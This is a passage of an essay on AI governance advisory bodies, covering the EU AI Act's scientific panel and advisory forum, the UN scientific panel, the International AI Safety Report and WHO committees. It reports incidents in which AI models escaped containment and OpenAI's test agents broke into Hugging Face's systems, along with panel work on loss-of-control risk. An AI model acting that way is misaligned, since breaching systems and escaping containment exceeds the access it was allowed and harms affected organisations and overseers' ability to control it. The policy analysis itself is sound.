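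The public debate that the commission had requested took place in the summer of 2003, alongside a review by a panel of scientists. The debate closed on 18 July and the scientists published their report three days later, so people debated GM crops without the review meant to inform them. More than half of those who returned a feedback form said they never wanted the crops grown, although people with strong views were probably more likely to take part. Ministers had both results before they decided, but they could not give the public's answer equal weight because the law allowed refusals only on scientific grounds.

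### The EU's panel and forum

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel and an advisory forum as separate bodies. The European Commission announced the members of both on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The table compares them with the main international bodies on AI.

| Body | Members or participants | Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts in a personal capacity | Advise and warn regulators about general-purpose AI | Planning its first studies |
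| EU advisory forum | 174 from companies, universities and civil society, plus EU agencies and standards bodies | Advise on applying the AI Act | Has co-chairs and rules of procedure |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Assess the evidence on AI | Has published a preliminary report and one brief |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies, academics and civil society | Discuss how to govern AI | Has met once, in Geneva |
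| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI | Has published two full reports |

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sets out the selection rules for the EU panel. Applicants could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, when they applied or during their two-year term. They had to declare five years of jobs, consultancies and research funding, including money that went to their institution, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The Commission also aims for a balance of nationality and gender, with one to three experts from each member state where suitable candidates exist. The rules do not mention a balance of values or opinions about AI.

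A year before the call, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest on the panel instead of managing them. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) warns that AI companies have spent heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL also pointed out that companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. If there were too few experts without conflicts, it suggested considering those with conflicts for the forum.

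The Commission's rules meet part of this demand. They exclude company employees and consultants. A professor whose department receives a grant from an AI company has to disclose it but is not automatically excluded. ICCL was rather optimistic about the supply of candidates. It predicted in its letter that the Commission would easily find enough truly neutral academic experts, even though it quoted a US official who said they were increasingly rare.

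A ban on current ties still lets the panel draw on some inside knowledge from former employees, such as Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Hilton, who was a researcher there. But their knowledge of the company's unpublished work will go out of date quickly.

Members without company ties can still share assumptions and make the same mistakes. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the panel's 60 experts are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The five are a small minority, but a chair has more influence than an ordinary member.

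The panel's most important power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI. The implementing regulation requires at least a simple majority for an alert because of the possible consequences for the company concerned. Rudner's argument applies to this vote, since members who agree on the probability of harm may disagree about whether it justifies an alert. The panel could reduce the problem by publishing its members' estimates of that probability with each decision.

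The panel is also less separate from officials than it is from companies. The AI Office and the Commission's research service run its secretariat, which chooses members for particular tasks after consulting the chair. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to hold hearings with stakeholders. The secretariat saves the experts a lot of administration, but it also lets the AI Office, which receives their warnings, influence what they work on.

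The experts have already contributed to enforcement. They held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed since. When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, its members were still deciding what to study on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It is too early to judge how accurate their advice is.

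### The forum's balance of interests

The EU AI Act requires its advisory forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a staff member on the forum, doubts that the membership is balanced. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. This figure alone does not show that business dominates, because academics also count as non-commercial. But the 36 may include trade associations, which can also register as non-profits. A better count would record whose interests each member represents.

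ECNL also complains that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to finish choosing the members. The forum therefore missed consultations in early 2026 on banned and high-risk uses of AI. The scientific panel did not exist then either, so the delay gave experts no advantage over stakeholders, and officials had no formal advice from either body.

On 16 November the forum adopted its rules and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the analytics company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The members discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which the AI Office may want advice.

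According to the European Commission, the forum gives its opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents member states, asks for them. The panel can send an alert without being asked. An official could therefore ignore the forum more easily than the panel, by asking it few questions or asking them late.

The two bodies talk to each other. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the panel's chair and vice-chair attended the forum's November meeting, and that leaders of both bodies met the AI Board two days later. Such meetings could help with the problem seen with the Cumbrian farmers if forum members use them to question the experts' assumptions as well as to exchange news.

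### The UN's panel and the call for licences

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the panel for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The choice of members was political, since the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objections.

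The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, covering both the benefits and the risks of AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the members' view that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, so the participants, unlike the British public in 2003, had the science before they talked, though they had little time to read it. They included companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

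In September the panel published a brief about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. The members separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, and they did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists, except that the members gave no numbers.

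The same announcement says that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling" and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. These are partly judgements about how much risk is acceptable and who should deal with it. A government that prefers to leave safety to companies could reasonably say that the panel had started to advocate a position.

The line became harder to see that week, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, addressed the UN Security Council. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for governments to license frontier AI. The panel's announcement had not proposed licensing. Scientists are entitled to political opinions, and Bengio may well be right about licensing, but listeners could easily mistake a chair's proposal for the panel's. That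 gives opponents of licensing a reason to distrust the panel's evidence.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel. If the three bodies agree about a danger, governments should not count that as three independent confirmations.

### A report without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, each shortly before a later summit. The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how well possible safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the authors have the final say over the text.

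This gives governments less control than they have over the UN's climate panel, where their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Their approval makes it harder for a government to disown the summary later, but the process also lets delegates weaken the wording. Choosing more freedom for the AI report probably meant giving up some of that commitment from governments.

They also record disagreement differently from the EU's expert group on AI, which cut its section on long-term risk to a footnote. The 2025 edition reports agreement that current systems could not cause a loss of control, then sets out three views on the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Including a view did not commit the other authors to it, so nobody had to threaten to resign to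 keep one out.

This method also has a drawback, since "some experts" could mean three people or 50. A minister needs to know whether a view is common among specialists or held by a few, and an anonymous poll of the authors would show this. Even a report without recommendations involves some choices about policy. The authors concentrate on the risks of general-purpose AI and say little about its benefits or about harm from simpler systems, so readers may conclude that those matter less.

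### Keeping the stages apart at the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long experience of the same problem. Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018) interviewed 35 senior WHO staff in 2016 for *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, asking what makes the committees work. The staff wanted committees to be independent of the WHO, of the members' employers and governments, and of the governments and donors who receive the advice. Some worried about donors in particular, because a foundation that pays for a committee may also be paying for a drug trial that the committee has to assess.

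However, advice can go unused if experts work too far from policymakers. One interviewee described a 2011 report on the rules for international health emergencies as technically excellent, but said little happened afterwards because nobody had discussed its recommendations with policymakers. Another thought scientists should review the evidence alone and then involve policymakers in drafting the recommendations, to keep them realistic.

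Gopinathan and colleagues recommend separating the stages of the work, which doesn't necessarily require two bodies. Scientists would first assess the evidence. The committee would then consider cost, feasibility and what stakeholders want, and publish who contributed what and how it affected the result. WHO already does some of this. For example, it lets funders watch a meeting but not assess evidence or help write the advice.

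The WHO's advisory group on vaccines works similarly. According to *Systematic Analysis of Evidence and Sound Expert Assessment* (Kieny and Moorthy, 2018), the group's chair invites stakeholders to speak in open sessions, but only members draft the recommendations. The paper also advises committees to include people who will challenge accepted views, and not to treat a member's silence as agreement.

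Working in stages could have helped in Cumbria, because the farmers would have met the scientists before anyone finished the advice. It doesn't fully answer Jasanoff, since someone still decides which comments belong to which stage. But if the committee publishes those decisions, outsiders can dispute them.

Gopinathan and colleagues report the experience of the staff who run the committees. They interviewed none of the members and did not compare how well different committees performed. All three researchers had worked for the WHO or advised it. One interviewee admitted that the WHO sometimes convenes a committee for political cover, and separating the stages would not change that motive.

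Separate bodies can also confuse the public. Three WHO groups considered a tax on sugary drinks, and two supported it. The third, a commission of governments, companies, charities and academics, left the tax out of its recommendations in 2018. Its job was to build agreement on political messages, not to assess evidence, but it described its recommendations as evidence-based. Readers could therefore think that the evidence for the tax was weak. The WHO's director-general quickly wrote on Twitter that such taxes work. None of the three groups had used the formal evidence review that the WHO considers the most rigorous, so he could not cite a finding from it.
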